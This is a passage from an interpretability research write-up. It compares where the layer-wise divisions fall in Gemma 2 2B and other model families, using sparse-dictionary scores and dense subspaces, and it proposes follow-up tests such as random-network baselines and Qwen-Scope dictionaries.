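The two divisions don't coincide. The dense subspace changes at layers 5 to 9, while input scores are still high. Both changes in the scores come later, within the middle cluster, where the dense subspace stays similar. Layer 20 belongs to either the middle or the late part of the network, depending on the measure.

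Some of the mismatch arises because the measures cover different latents. The scores are averages over 100 latents drawn at random from each layer, nearly all of them sparse. Dense latents make up well under 1% of the dictionary in most layers, and many represent position, the subject of a passage or other information that can stay useful while the typical latent becomes more closely related to the output. A model could therefore change how it treats individual words at one depth and how it tracks this more general information at another.

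The scores are also more exposed to the faults of the logit lens, because they use it to choose the tokens for every latent, while the subspace comparison doesn't use it. But how distinct the clusters are depends on the density threshold. The shared seed in Gemma Scope can't easily explain the clusters. It could make all layers look more similar than they are, but that wouldn't explain why layers 0 to 4 differ from layers 10 to 22.

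Between about 38% and 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found words that the model doesn't write. This range is close to that of the middle cluster in Gemma 2 2B, and both measures respond to content that persists over a passage. With only two models and two unrelated methods, the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

### Families without the key tests

Heap and colleagues ran their comparison with random networks only on Pythia. The curves for GPT-2, Gemma, Llama and Qwen have no such comparison, although it requires only a second set of dictionaries. Gemma 2 should be a priority because its tied embeddings might produce high input scores without any learning in the layers. If a re-randomized Gemma 2 with its original embeddings had high input scores at every depth, training would explain why the scores fall in the trained model. If the scores also fell in the random version,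 the first of Arad and colleagues' boundaries would be weak evidence of what the model has learned.

Arad and colleagues tested input and output scores only on Gemma 2. The same test could be run on Llama-3.1-8B, which has dictionaries at every layer, but the input score would need a different token list because the model's embeddings are untied. Sun and colleagues' clusters come from one model, and Lad and colleagues' main comparison of swapped and deleted layers covers only GPT-2 and Pythia.

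Qwen has the least evidence from dictionaries. Its results in the table come from neurons and probes, and the study that doubled the share of concept latents by averaging over chunks used a single layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. The Qwen-Scope dictionaries now cover every layer of seven models with the same sparsity rule. Researchers could use them to test the three predictions, with the thirds and cut-offs fixed in advance, on a family whose results didn't help shape those predictions.
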